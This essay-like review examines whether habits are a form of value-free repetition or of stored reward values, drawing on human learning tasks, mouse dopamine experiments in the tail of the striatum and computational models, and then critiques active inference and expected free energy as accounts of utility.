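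The forced-response results support the claim that practised responses can compete with current goals. They don't show that habitual and goal-directed responses come from separate systems, because Schwöbel and colleagues' Bayesian agent also relies more on its past choices when it has little time. A mistake at 400 milliseconds by someone who had practised very little wouldn't be enough to identify a habit, because she might just have been slow to work out the new answer. The important comparison is between well-practised and little-practised responses at the same speed.

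### Habits outside the laboratory

The laboratory experiments may also be too short. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took an average of 66 days to form a new habit, ranging from 18 to 254. The key pressing lasted only three days, although some people in Amsterdam pressed more than 19,000 times. If a habit needs many separate occasions to form, thousands of presses in a few sessions may not be enough.

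Other studies outside the laboratory help explain why the time varies so much. Melnikoff and colleagues describe work by McCloskey and Johnson, who asked people how automatic everyday behaviours felt. Behaviours felt more automatic when people repeated them more often, found them more rewarding and performed them in stable settings. Reward and a stable setting mattered most for complicated behaviours. In another study, people who practised sequences of finger movements on a phone became faster and more consistent, relied less on cues, and kept going when the app stopped showing rewards.

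But an action can become automatic and still respond to goals. A practised driver may change gear without thinking, yet stop doing so immediately in a car with an automatic gearbox. The phone study comes closer to testing for habit, but removing a message about rewards doesn't make the rewards worthless.

A field experiment with stale popcorn provides better evidence. People with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate more of the stale popcorn there than other people did, but their habit didn't predict how much they ate in a meeting room. Staleness lowers the value of popcorn much as devaluation does, and these people could taste the staleness with every mouthful. If they had eaten more because they liked popcorn more, they should also have eaten more in the meeting room. The study's weakness is that the researchers relied on people's reports of their habits instead of giving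 some people more practice.

### Could a leftover goal explain the slip?

Psychologists who think that goals drive all behaviour can accept most of these findings. Kruglanski and Szumowska would attribute the commuter's left turn to a leftover goal. Similarly, these psychologists could say that a cinema activates the goal of enjoying a film in the usual way, with popcorn. According to Melnikoff and colleagues, De Houwer argues that researchers should not define habits as responses driven by stimuli, because that definition assumes the mechanism. He prefers a single model in which goals always come between a situation and an action.

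More specifically, Eder and Dignath propose that people act out of habit when the effort of choosing something else outweighs the expected benefit. O'Reilly and colleagues' model also has one system, which proposes an action, predicts its result, and then accepts or rejects the action. When speed is important, the system accepts the first action proposed, which is usually the familiar one.

The human devaluation experiments are good evidence for these psychologists' view. When people clearly understand that an outcome has become bad, most stop pursuing it, however long they have practised. Many of those who persist have a reason, such as still wanting the food.

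Wood and colleagues reply that familiar surroundings are enough to prompt a practised response. Melnikoff and colleagues, including Wood, add in an editorial that features of automatic behaviour tend to occur together when people have repeated an action in the same way. They consider it an open question how well single-system models will explain habits. The popcorn experiment favours Wood's side, unless someone can measure the supposed cinema goal separately. The clustering of automatic features is weaker evidence, because a single system that had learned to pursue a goal efficiently might also act quickly and with little awareness.

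An experiment could distinguish an outdated goal from a practised response by giving two responses the same outcome. Suppose people learn to press a different key for each of two pictures, and both keys earn the same silver coin. They practise with one picture 1,000 times over several weeks and with the other 50 times. The experimenter then tells them that silver coins now cost them money and that a third key avoids the loss. After checking that each person has understood, the experimenter has them respond when a beep sounds, either 300 or 800 milliseconds after a picture appears.

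If mistakes come from an outdated desire for silver, people should make them about equally often with both pictures, because both lead to the same coin. If the pictures trigger practised responses directly, people should make more mistakes with the well-practised picture than with the other at 300 milliseconds, and few with either at 800. Both pictures would need to have been shown equally recently, because Giesen and colleagues found that recency predicted responses in their task better than past repetition did.

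A defender of goals could reply that practice makes a picture bring the coin to mind faster. The experimenter could check this by sometimes asking people to name the coin at the same speed. If they named it equally well for both pictures but still made more mistakes with the practised one, faster memory for the coin would not explain the difference. The experimenter could also test Eder and Dignath's proposal by varying the size of the loss. If people slip because avoiding the mistake isn't worth the effort, they should slip less often when the loss is ten times as large.

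## Do habits store value or only repetition?

A practised response can compete with a person's current goals when she has to answer quickly, but we can't tell from this competition what practice has stored. According to the two-controller theory, practice stores an estimate of the reward that an action brings. Habit is then a form of utility maximisation that takes little computation and goes wrong only when the estimate is inaccurate or out of date. An older view is that people and animals strengthen a response simply by making it. If that is right, part of their behaviour is not aimed at reward, and someone could form a habit of doing something that had never benefited her.

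Legler and colleagues trace both ideas to the psychologist Edward Thorndike, who proposed them more than a century ago. His law of effect, that animals repeat actions that lead to reward, became a foundation of reinforcement learning. His law of exercise, that they repeat past actions regardless of reward, is less well known.

The outcome devaluation test can't distinguish a stored value from a record of repetition, because neither includes what the outcome is worth now. They differ in how they change after a failure. If the commuter made the old left turn and ended up at the empty car park, a stored value of turning left would fall, but a record of repetition would count the turn like any other.

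### A habit that ignores reward

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits Without Values*, gave the law of exercise a mathematical form. Let H(s, a) be the strength of the habit of taking action a in situation s. After each action, the agent updates the strengths for that situation:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[1 − H(s, a)] for the action it took,

H(s, b) ← H(s, b) − αH(s, b) for every other action.

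Neither line includes reward. The term in square brackets is the action prediction error for the action taken. It is large when the agent does something unusual for that situation and close to zero when it acts as usual.

A separate goal-directed controller calculates the value Q(s, a) of each action. Leaving out some scaling constants, the agent favours the action with the highest

wH(s, a) + (1 − w)Q(s, a).

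The weight w rises as habits strengthen and falls when outcomes depend closely on what the agent does. Suppose the commuter's habit strength is 1 for left and 0 for right, and the value of each turn is her chance of arriving on time, 0.09 for left and 0.9 for right. The left turn has the higher total when w is above about 0.45.

With long training, a simulated animal develops a strong habit and a high w, so it keeps pressing a lever after the food has lost its value or no longer depends on the lever. The model also reproduces the tendency to repeat recent choices whether or not they were rewarded, and it forms habits faster on interval schedules than on ratio schedules. This difference between schedules depends on how the model sets w. Ratio schedules encourage fast pressing, so if only repetition mattered, rats should form habits sooner on those schedules.

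The learning rate α determines how long a habit lasts. If the commuter starts with strengths of 0.5 and α is 0.1, 20 left turns raise the left habit to 0.94, and six right turns then bring it below 0.5. After six years of left turns, it would take seven right turns. So with a constant learning rate, years of practice may strengthen a habit hardly more than the first few weeks do. A rate of 0.001 would make the six-year habit last for more than 500 right turns, but 20 left turns would hardly create a habit.

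To explain how a brain might carry out both kinds of learning, Bogacz (2020) proposed in *Dopamine Role in Learning and Action Inference* that some dopamine neurons signal reward prediction errors to a goal-directed system, while others signal the difference between the chosen action and the habitual one. Neuroscientists already knew that dopamine neurons differ. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, note that the activity of only 55 to 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons recorded in the classic monkey experiments resembled reward prediction errors, and that the pattern is clearest in neurons projecting to the ventral striatum.

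### Two dopamine signals in mice

In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) looked for Bogacz's other signal in the tail (rear) of the striatum. Thirsty mice poked their noses into a central port and heard a burst of overlapping tones. They then had to go to one side port if the tones were mostly low and the other if they were mostly high. A fluorescent sensor measured dopamine in the tail and in the ventral striatum.

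Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain. It hardly responded to reward, and leaving out the sound made no significant difference. The movement response shrank as the mice learned, and changes in speed and turning angle explained little of the decline. If the signal had reflected only movement, it should have stayed the same as long as the mice moved in the same way. Signals in the two regions often changed in opposite directions.

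| Change in the task | Response to the sound in the ventral striatum | Response to the movement in the tail |
|---|---|---|
| The mouse learns the task | Grows | Shrinks |
| It makes the same correct choice for the same sound twice running | Larger the next time | Smaller the next time |
| White noise replaces a familiar sound | Smaller | Larger |

The white noise is the most informative case because the mice made a familiar movement after an unfamiliar sound. The movement was no longer predictable in that situation, so the error in predicting it should have increased. Rewards that were larger or smaller than expected changed the ventral signal but not the signal in the tail.

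To test whether the signal causes learning, Greenstreet and colleagues used light to release extra dopamine in the tail on one side of the brain as the mice made their choices. They did so only when the sound favoured the port on the opposite side. Over a session, the mice became more likely to choose that port. They were no more likely to choose it on the stimulated trials, so the dopamine was not just pushing them towards it. Releasing extra dopamine when the mice learned the outcome of their choice had no effect.

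The extra dopamine did not act like a reward either. Mice neither sought out nor avoided places where they received it in the tail of the striatum. When they chose freely between ports with no sound to guide them, dopamine in the ventral striatum drew them to the stimulated port, but dopamine in the tail did not. Dopamine in the tail seems to strengthen the link between a situation and an action without making the action more attractive in general.

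After a larger natural signal in the tail, mice were also more likely to repeat their choice and follow a similar path to the port. These analyses used only four and six mice, so they are weaker evidence than the stimulation results.

### What repetition cannot learn

Greenstreet and colleagues destroyed the tail of the striatum in mice before training. These mice learned more slowly than healthy mice and never performed as well. Removing only the dopamine neurons that project to this region had much the same effect. The region therefore helps mice learn a rewarded task, even though its dopamine signal does not encode reward.

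A simulation suggests how this can happen. An agent that learned only from reward prediction errors solved the task, but one that learned only from action prediction errors never did, because it began by choosing left and right equally often and continued to do so. An agent that used both kinds of error learned fastest, but the action prediction errors didn't help until it had begun to choose consistently. If reward learning gets a mouse to choose correctly 65 per cent of the time, repetition reinforces the correct link more often than the wrong one.

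The mice followed the same order. Switching off neurons in the tail with light had no significant effect early in training, but the effect began to grow consistently once the mice were correct on more than about 65 per cent of trials. In expert mice, silencing the tail with a drug impaired performance, but using the same drug in the dorsomedial striatum, which researchers associate with goal-directed learning, did not.

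In Miller and colleagues' model, something has to set w, which raises the familiar question of what regulates the two systems. The simulated mouse needs no separate regulator because its reward system's stored action preferences decay when rewards are no longer surprising, and repetition gradually takes over. The decay is an assumption, though it agrees with the silencing results.

These experiments concern one region and one task, and they leave some doubt about the signal. Greenstreet and colleagues excluded eight mice whose dopamine responded to reward, which they took to mean that the recording fibres had missed the tail. They checked this by examining the brains of six of the eight. The exclusion may well have been right, but it makes the absence of reward responses in the remaining mice weaker evidence. The results from stimulation and white noise don't depend on the exclusion. Task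 events also explained only 5.5 per cent of the variation in the tail's dopamine, compared with 31 per cent in the ventral striatum. Other laboratories have found that dopamine in the tail responds to threats such as air puffs, and Greenstreet and colleagues found this in the same mice. They suggest that different neurons may carry the two signals.

A dopamine signal that ignores reward does not have to produce habits either. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) presented rats with pairs of neutral cues, A before B and C before D, without food. In two parts of the striatum outside the tail, dopamine responses to the predicted cues B and D fell further than those to A and C. In one of these regions, the researchers also tested the cues in reverse order, and the responses to B and D returned at once.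 After B alone had come to signal food, control rats also looked for food when A was presented. They had learned the order of events, which an animal needs to know in order to plan. Evidence that the tail stores habits therefore has to come from its effect on actions, and Greenstreet and colleagues did not report whether trained mice kept choosing a port after its reward had lost its value.

### Mistakes that people repeat

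Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, examined whether human reward learning requires stored values. She reanalysed seven datasets from 594 people, including children and patients with schizophrenia. In six of the datasets, people learned by trial and error which of three keys was correct for each image in a set of two to six. Each image appeared 10 to 15 times, and the feedback was always truthful.

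A person learning which key to press for each of two images can remember which key she last pressed for each and whether it was correct. With six images, she forgets more, and a slower kind of learning has to contribute. Researchers had usually assumed that this slower learning was model-free control, in which a wrong answer lowers the stored value of the key.

Collins tested this assumption by looking at people's errors. Each image had two wrong keys, and someone who learns from her mistakes should usually err next with the one she has pressed less often. People did this when there were few images. With six images, their past errors no longer seemed to matter in four of the five datasets that included sets of that size. In two datasets, people learning large sets came to favour the wrong key they had pressed more often.

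Collins modelled the probability of pressing a key as

ρ × (its probability under working memory) + (1 − ρ) × (its probability under the slow process).

Here ρ falls once the number of images exceeds the person's memory capacity. If she can hold three images in mind and ρ is 0.8 for a set of three, it is 0.4 for a set of six.

When the slow process learned values, the model predicted that people would avoid past errors more than they did. This was true even if the stored values ignored negative feedback altogether, because working memory still steered people away from known errors. The slow process had to push in the opposite direction. In the best model, it treated wrong answers as if they were correct:

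H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[1 − H(s, a)].

The strengths of the other keys stay the same, unlike in Miller and colleagues' rule. If all three keys start at 1/3 and α is 0.1, pressing a wrong key raises its strength to 0.40. A value learner with the same learning rate would lower it to 0.30.

Collins compared the models using a measure that rewards accuracy and penalises extra parameters. The model that combined working memory with this habit-like process had the best average score in all six datasets. It also scored best in the seventh, where 34 people learned from feedback that was sometimes misleading. Adding forgetting to the value learner didn't explain the errors, and neither did a general bias towards particular keys. Adding a preference for keys that were useful for several images, which the theory of information costs predicts, didn't help either.

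However, the winning model includes a parameter that can make a wrong answer strengthen a response less than a correct one does, so it isn't a model of pure repetition. If this parameter halved the effect of a wrong answer, the key's strength would rise to 0.37 instead of 0.40.

These results rule out the standard value-learning models that Collins tested as full explanations of the slow process, but they don't show that people store no values. A model that combined working memory, habit and value learning also reproduced the pattern of errors, although it fitted less well once Collins took its complexity into account. She accepts that value learning might contribute more in other tasks.

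The term "habit-like" is also cautious, because the effect forms within a dozen or so presentations of an image. A person may remember which key she pressed for the image but forget that the response was wrong. She would then repeat the error without having acquired a lasting disposition.

Collins's simulations may explain why researchers have so often found evidence of stored values. Her agents chose between two options, one of which usually paid more often. When they learned only by repeating past choices, they performed at chance. When they also remembered the last reward from each option, they chose the better one more often, and their habits came to resemble the preferences of a value learner. In a task with only two choices, an experimenter could easily mistake such habits for stored values.

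### Sequences, posts and points

Legler and colleagues' experiment, in which seventy people moved across a grid, provides less direct evidence for learning by repetition. As a group, they used the marked default sequence on 53.3 per cent of trials in the first half and 55.2 per cent in the second, an increase that could easily be due to chance. The model with a count of past sequences fitted the group best, but it was the best model for only 27 of the 70 individuals. Those 27 increased their use of the default from 46.2 to 51.6 per cent. For most of the others, the estimated tendency to repeat was small, so the model's predictions were nearly the same as those of the other models.

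The rival models based choices on expected reward, and one added a constant preference for the default. None stored the average reward a sequence had earned over the whole experiment. People who learned such values might also have come to favour sequences that had often been well rewarded. The comparison therefore suggests that the past influenced people's choices beyond the rewards they currently expected, but it does not show whether they had stored repetition or value.

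Posting on Twitter provides evidence against an account based on repetition alone. *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* compared seven models of the time between posts, using data from 2,696 users. People tended to post again sooner after an unexpectedly popular post, which should not happen if they only repeated their usual timing. Simulated users also did this if they combined habit with reward learning, but not if they had habit alone.

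The effect was nearly three times as large in the real data as in the simulated users with both processes, so the model probably underestimates how much people learn from reward. The objection that economists faced with milk also applies to the model's habit component. Someone who posts often throughout an election campaign will have similar gaps between posts for weeks, even if repetition has not strengthened a habit.

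A different approach is to let a computer search for the learning rule. Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, used a language model to write and revise short programs that predict choices, and selected those that were accurate and simple. In their human dataset, people pressed one of four keys to earn between 1 and 100 points. The programs replaced the chosen key's old value with the latest reward, rather than averaging its rewards over time, while the values of the other keys drifted towards the recent average.

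This implies that a high reward on the last trial makes people more likely to repeat their choice, while high rewards on earlier trials make them more likely to switch. Kasenberg and colleagues found this pattern in the data, and ordinary value learning does not predict it. The finding supports Collins's emphasis on working memory.

Two of the programs also included a tendency to repeat that disappeared as soon as the person chose something else. The data fit this too, because even after a long run of presses on one key, a single press of another erased the tendency to go back. But the commuter could still turn left out of habit after one successful right turn, so some of the repetition that researchers measure in short tasks may have little to do with lasting habits.

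### Reward selects what people repeat

In most of these experiments, people and animals began to repeat an action because they were looking for reward. If a planner makes the best choice 80 per cent of the time, then under Miller and colleagues' rule the strength of the habit of making that choice will settle at around 0.8, even though the habit system has never registered a reward. Greenstreet and colleagues therefore suggest that links formed by repetition indirectly store the long-term value of an action. They think such links are useful because short-term changes in reward don't disturb them. In the corresponding region of the monkey brain, links between stimuli and actions last for more than 100 days without reward.

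So a value-free learning rule can still help an agent maximise utility if something else usually chooses good actions and the world doesn't change too much. But the rule will strengthen a bad action if the agent repeats it often enough, for example because someone forces the agent to.

The repeated errors in Collins's data are the best human evidence that a response can grow stronger without reward. The stimulation of mice is more direct evidence of a cause, but it took place on trials when the stimulated choice was also correct. Neither experiment spent weeks or months training an action that was useless from the start, so they don't show how strong a habit could become without reward.

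### Counts, stored plans and priors

These results most favour the Bayesian models that learn a prior from past actions, as Bogacz's does. Schwöbel and colleagues' agent keeps counts of its past actions, which fade over time. Once the counts settle at a total of 20, each action moves its share of the total one-twentieth of the way towards 1, which is the same update as Miller and colleagues' rule with α equal to 0.05. An action prediction error could therefore be the signal that updates a Bayesian prior.

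Maisto and colleagues' agent fits less well, because it stores the results of its planning. It has no reason to strengthen a key it knows is wrong, or to favour a port because of extra dopamine, unless the dopamine also affected its planning. Friston and colleagues' agent learns a habit by copying its own goal-directed behaviour, which is consistent with the late involvement of the tail of the striatum in mice. These experiments provide little evidence about FitzGerald and colleagues' competing models of the environment or Han and colleagues' network of intentions.

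Evidence for a learned record of past actions does not by itself support Bayesian inference, because the models combine habits and goals differently. Suppose the commuter's habit gives the left turn a probability of 0.9, and her goals alone would give it 0.1. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds and gives a probability of 0.5. A mixture with equal weights, as Collins's model could use, averages the probabilities and also gives 0.5. Now suppose her goals give the left turn only 0.01, because she has an important appointment at the new building. The Bayesian probability falls to 0.08, while the mixture probability falls only to 0.46.

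Greenstreet and colleagues found that mice were more likely to repeat their last choice when the sound was ambiguous, as expected if habit is a prior. But this analysis used only four mice and didn't compare different ways of combining habit with other information. Even clear evidence that the two are multiplied would show only how the prior affects choice, not whether the goal-directed part of the calculation uses expected free energy or ordinary expected utility.

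## Does free energy explain utility or rename it?

Proponents of active inference often regard expected utility as a special case of expected free energy rather than a rival to it. Critics reply that active inference only renames utility. Cases where the two theories recommend different actions help test both claims.

### Utility as a special case

An agent that minimises expected free energy, G, maximises expected utility plus expected information gain, if utility is taken to be ln P(o), the logarithm of the preference distribution. *Sophisticated Inference* (2020) presents several older theories as special cases of this rule. An agent without preferences only seeks information, and an agent that puts no value on information maximises expected utility. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) makes a similar claim. *Active Inference with People* (2026), which uses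 active inference to choose experiments while they are running, treats ln P(o) as the reward for an outcome.

The algebra linking utility to free energy is right. Given a utility function u over a finite list of outcomes, we can define a probability distribution P(o) proportional to e^(u(o)). If all policies bring the same amount of information, the policy with the lowest expected free energy, G, has the highest expected utility.

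Kuhn tests a stronger claim, the "subsumption thesis", that expected utility as economists use it is an edge case of active inference. Proponents support it with simulations of a T-shaped maze like the simulated rat's, with a cue, a reward of 1 in one arm and a punishment of −1 in the other. In one version, the agent again has two moves and can't leave an arm after entering it. The proponents report that a utility maximiser is indifferent to the cue and performs badly. But guessing has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, while checking the cue and then collecting the reward has a utility of 1, so a utility maximiser should check the cue. It would be indifferent only if it had to choose both moves before setting off, because it then couldn't use the cue to find the reward.

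In another version, the agent can leave the wrong arm and correct its mistake. Guessing earns a total of 2 half the time and 0 otherwise, while checking the cue first earns 1 for certain. An agent whose utility equals its reward is indifferent between the two, which the proponents consider a defect. Kuhn replies that economists have long used a concave utility function, in which each extra unit of reward adds less utility, to represent caution. If utility is the square root of the total reward, guessing has an expected utility of 0.71 and checking the cue has a utility of 1. The simulations therefore show only that active inference differs from maximising the reward itself.

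### Two mountains

Kuhn also describes a paraglider who can climb either of two mountains. She has a 0.6 chance of reaching the top of the first, which is 1 kilometre high, and a 0.4 chance of reaching the top of the second, which is 1.5 kilometres high. If she fails, she ends up in a chasm, which is worth nothing.

| | Lower mountain | Higher mountain |
|---|---|---|
| Expected height (km) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
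| Expected utility, if utility is the square root of height | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Expected free energy, if ln P(o) follows height (nats) | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Expected free energy, if ln P(o) follows the square root of height (nats) | 0.69 | 0.80 |

A risk-averse utility maximiser climbs the lower mountain. Kuhn's active inference agent, whose preference distribution follows height, is indifferent, because the two climbs have the same expected height and the same uncertainty about the outcome. The last row shows that it also chooses the lower mountain if the concave utility function is built into its preference distribution. Kuhn doubts that active inference can allow each agent its own utility function, given its proponents' physicalist outlook. The mathematics allows it, but the paraglider's caution then comes entirely from a utility function that the researcher supplied.

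Kuhn finds a closer match with a utility maximiser that has limited capacity to deliberate. The limit is on how far deliberation can move the agent's probabilities for outcomes from where they started. Kuhn shows that if this maximiser can observe the state of the world, it minimises the same divergence as an active inference agent.

This result depends on assuming that the preference distribution is the same whichever action the agent takes. Without that assumption, maximising the limited agent's objective gives each action a score of

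(1/β) ln Σ P(s|a) e^(βU(s)),

where a larger β means a weaker limit. With β at 1 and utility equal to height, the lower mountain scores 0.71 and the higher one 0.87. This agent would climb the higher mountain, while the active inference agent is still indifferent.

When the agent can't observe the state directly, the two theories differ even under Kuhn's assumption. The limited agent gains from any randomness in its observations, while the active inference agent gains only from observations that reveal something about hidden states. Suppose a driver knows exactly where she is and can pass either a steady green lamp or one that is green or amber at random. If she likes both colours equally, an active inference agent in her place would be indifferent between the lamps, but a limited agent would prefer the random one by 0.69 nats.

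### Tossing a coin for dinner

Minimising divergence from a preference distribution also differs from maximising utility in how it treats randomness, whatever utility function defines the distribution. Suppose a diner's preference distribution gives curry and noodles a probability of 0.5 each. If she is certain to order one particular dish, the divergence from her preferences is ln(1/0.5), or 0.69 nats. If she tosses a fair coin to decide, the probabilities of her outcomes match her preferences exactly, so the divergence is zero. A divergence minimiser would therefore prefer the toss, while a utility maximiser would be indifferent, because she likes the dishes equally and eats one of them either way.

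The preference for tossing breaks the independence axiom. If curry and noodles are equally good, then mixing each half and half with noodles should give two equally good lotteries. The first is the coin toss and the second is noodles for certain, so the axiom requires indifference between them. The commuter's slight preference for a route that makes her late one day in ten has the same cause.

An agent can even turn down a certain outcome for a lottery in which every outcome is worse. Suppose the diner's preferences are 0.4 for pizza and 0.3 each for curry and noodles. The divergence is 0.92 nats for pizza and 1.20 for curry or noodles, but only 0.51 for a fair coin toss between curry and noodles. She therefore chooses the toss, although she prefers pizza to both dishes.

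Stronger preferences prevent this. If all her utilities are three times as large, the distribution becomes 0.54, 0.23 and 0.23, and she chooses pizza because it has the lower score, 0.61 nats against 0.78 for the toss. Tripling the utilities wouldn't change an expected utility maximiser's choice. Kuhn writes that the two kinds of agent behave alike only if the utility in one theory is a positive affine transformation of the reward in the other. That condition isn't sufficient, because multiplying the utilities also changes how much a free energy minimiser values randomness compared with food.

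The value of the toss also depends on how a researcher models it. If the result is a hidden state that the diner discovers, she gains 0.69 nats of information. If it is only noise in her observations, an ambiguity of 0.69 nats cancels the advantage. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) compares the theories on a choice between a certain and a random outcome. It notes that active inference has to combine the agent's model of the world with its desires in a single function. Utility theory avoids this problem by keeping them separate.

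People also break the independence axiom, so breaking it doesn't by itself make active inference a bad description of them. But active inference breaks the axiom in the opposite direction from people in the best-known example, which the economist Maurice Allais devised. His first choice is between a million for certain and a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of a million, a 10 per cent chance of five million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. His second is between an 11 per cent chance of a million and a 10 per cent chance of five million. Many people take the certain million in the first choice but try for the five million in the second.

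No utility function or preference distribution over the prizes allows both choices. Randomness makes the gamble 0.38 nats more attractive relative to the certain million, and the 11 per cent chance 0.02 nats more attractive relative to the 10 per cent chance. Both effects work against what people choose, which is the certain million and the 10 per cent chance.

### Wanting without expecting

Many critics object to treating preferences as expectations. Those who raise the dark-room problem ask why an animal that minimises surprise doesn't settle in a dark, quiet room, where it could predict everything. *The Problems with Prediction* sets out the usual reply, that surprise depends on what the animal's own model leads it to expect. If the model gives a probability of 0.9 to being well fed and 0.01 to starving in the dark, the surprise is 0.1 nats for being fed and 4.6 nats for starving, so the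 animal has a reason to leave.

However, an animal that learned from experience might come to expect hunger if it was hungry often enough. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (2024), explain that some theorists therefore give the animal optimistic priors, which evidence can't change. Following an argument by Klein, they reply that an animal must be able to revise what it pursues. If it learns that its water is contaminated, it should stop expecting to drink that water when thirsty. But if thirst alone could weaken the expectation, the animal would stop looking for water when it most needed some. A rule with exceptions for every such situation would be impossibly long.

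Junker and colleagues think that expected free energy avoids this problem by reintroducing desire. In the standard models, an agent stores its beliefs about the world separately from its preferred outcomes. An agent that prefers to see red but finds only blue will learn to expect blue and still prefer red. Its preferences guide its actions without changing to fit the evidence, which is what philosophers in the tradition of David Hume mean by a desire. Proponents often describe these preferences as prior beliefs, but in this mathematics a "belief" is any probability distribution.

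In *The utilitarian brain* (2023), Hemmatian, Varshney and colleagues criticise theories that reduce value to expectation or to information. A student who expects to fail an exam may still study because she wants to pass. Most routine samples contain no tumour, but doctors still want a cancer test that rarely misses one, even if it raises more false alarms. In both cases, people care about an outcome they consider unlikely.

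Treating information as the reward doesn't solve the problem. Gershman shows in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) that minimising a version of expected free energy without preferences amounts to seeking information if the agent infers exactly and each policy has a predictable outcome. Hemmatian and colleagues object that someone who sees the shape of a large animal at night usually keeps away rather than going closer to find out whether it is a deer or a leopard.

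They exempt models with a separate preference distribution from this criticism. In their restaurant example, a diner can go to a decent restaurant she knows or to a new one that is equally likely to be great or terrible. Suppose her preference distribution gives great, decent and terrible food probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The familiar restaurant then has an expected free energy of 1.20 nats and the new one 0.71, so she tries the new one because its value is lower. If she dislikes terrible food more, with preferences of 0.68, 0.30 and 0.02, the new one's value rises to 1.46 and she stays with the familiar one. The model can settle the conflict between safety and curiosity only because it includes how much she likes the food.

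A utility maximiser values information about the new restaurant only if it could improve a later choice, but the active inference agent values it at 0.69 nats even if she is leaving town in the morning.

Hemmatian and colleagues also mention people who fight for a political ideal when success is impossible. This example is less damaging to active inference than they suggest, because it is just as hard to explain with expected utility. If success has zero probability, it adds nothing to expected utility, however valuable it would be. These people must value something else, such as taking a stand, and either theory can include that as an outcome.

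The theory must explain where the separate preferences come from. Junker and colleagues discuss a proposal by Sajid and colleagues in which the agent learns to prefer the outcomes it observes most often. In simulations, an agent that met obstacles more often than its goal learned to seek out obstacles. Junker and colleagues compare this to someone who happens to order spaghetti slightly more often than other dishes, concludes that she likes it, and eats it for the rest of her life. People can learn from one bite that they dislike a food. Counting outcomes is a more plausible way to learn a habit than a desire. Proponents will struggle to keep a single learning rule while also explaining how people revise their desires independently of their beliefs.

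### A dispute about usefulness

Byrnes has a more practical objection in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*. The free energy principle is the general claim that anything that maintains itself acts as if it minimised free energy. Byrnes calls it a tautology, as some of its proponents do, and doubts that it helps anyone understand a brain. For example, suppose a heater comes on only when two thermostats both call for heat. An engineer can see at once what happens if one corner of the room stays warm. Someone who thinks of each thermostat as "predicting" a constant temperature would find the question much harder.

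He also argues that perception and action need different learning algorithms. When a prediction fails, the observation shows what the brain should have predicted, but a failed action doesn't show which other action would have worked. One equation may cover both cases, but it would hide this difference.

*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023) separates the principle from active inference, which further assumes that an agent has beliefs about the future and acts to make them come true. It also argues that two algorithms can form one larger system that is worth studying as a whole. Both points are fair. But the reply also favours active inference for being more general than reinforcement learning, which it treats as a limiting case. That is a weak reason to accept active inference as an account of any particular brain, because a more general theory rules out fewer kinds of behaviour.

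In December 2024, Byrnes added that people can want things they don't expect and expect things they don't want, and that this seems incompatible with active inference. The objection works against models that treat preferences as optimistic priors, but not against models in which an agent can expect blue while preferring red.

### What the complete class theorem proves

*The Emperor's New Pseudo-Theory* goes further than Byrnes and calls the free energy principle unscientific, because its defenders can reinterpret any result to fit it. Some defenders welcome this flexibility. Henriksen (2020), in *Variational Free Energy and Economics Optimizing With Biases and Bounded Rationality*, writes that any observed choice is optimal under some prior. He attributes this to the complete class theorem and uses it to question whether economists should call people irrational.

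The theorem, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, is narrower. It assumes a fixed loss function, which assigns a loss to each action in each possible state of the world. A decision rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. If there are finitely many states and the agent may choose at random, every admissible rule minimises expected loss for some prior over the states. With infinitely many states, the theorem needs further conditions, and some admissible rules may be only limits of rules that are optimal for a prior.

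Suppose a driver must turn left or right depending on whether her firm has moved, which she doesn't know. The wrong turn makes her 60 minutes late, and the correct one gets her there on time. A detour past both buildings always makes her 20 minutes late. The detour is admissible, and it is optimal if she gives the move a probability between one-third and two-thirds. Suppose roadworks then make the detour 40 minutes late. Tossing a coin between left and right would make her only 30 minutes late on average, whether or not the firm had moved. No prior makes the 40-minute detour optimal, because under any prior either left or right has an expected delay of 30 minutes or less.

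Henriksen's version would be true if the loss function could also change to fit her choice, because a loss function that treats all delays alike makes every choice optimal. He resolves what he calls a duality between losses and priors by equating them, but the theorem has content only if the loss function is fixed. The theorem also concerns beliefs about unknown states, so it doesn't show that a preference for an outcome is a belief. Henriksen acknowledges that many statements derived from it are unfalsifiable.

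### Any policy maximises something

Economists face the same charge, because any history of behaviour maximises a utility function that ranks it first. The same is true of any policy, meaning a rule that selects one action after each possible history of observations and actions. An economist can define a utility function that assigns 1 to a complete history if every action in it is the one the policy selects, and 0 otherwise. Following the policy always yields the maximum of 1, so the policy maximises expected utility in any environment.

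For example, a driver who turns either left or right each morning has 32 possible sequences of turns over five mornings. If she turns left every day, even after her firm has moved, an economist can assign a utility of 1 to five left turns and 0 to the other 31 sequences. This makes her a perfect utility maximiser, but the economist has only restated what she did.

Active inference allows a similar construction, in which the preference distribution is the distribution of histories that a policy produces. If the agent observes everything that happens, the divergence for that policy is zero, the lowest possible value. This works even for a policy that chooses at random, although a change in the environment may require a new preference distribution. Friston and colleagues admit that any behaviour has some set of preferences that will reproduce it, and because the two constructions are similar,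 the same point applies to utility maximisers.

Junker and colleagues point out that the free energy principle has a harmless as-if reading, which doesn't restrict the mechanisms inside an organism. Friedman defended utility maximisation in a similar way. Read this way, neither principle explains why a person has the preferences she has or how her brain acts on them.

### Restrictions that give the theories content

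To make either theory testable, researchers need to define the outcomes in advance, for example as arrival times at work. They also need to estimate a person's utilities or preference distribution from one set of choices and use them, unchanged, to predict another. The same applies to Hemmatian and colleagues' model, which adds expected utility to a penalty for prediction error. They let the weights on the two parts vary with the situation and suggest estimating them in each study. If researchers could set new weights for every choice, the model would rule out very little.

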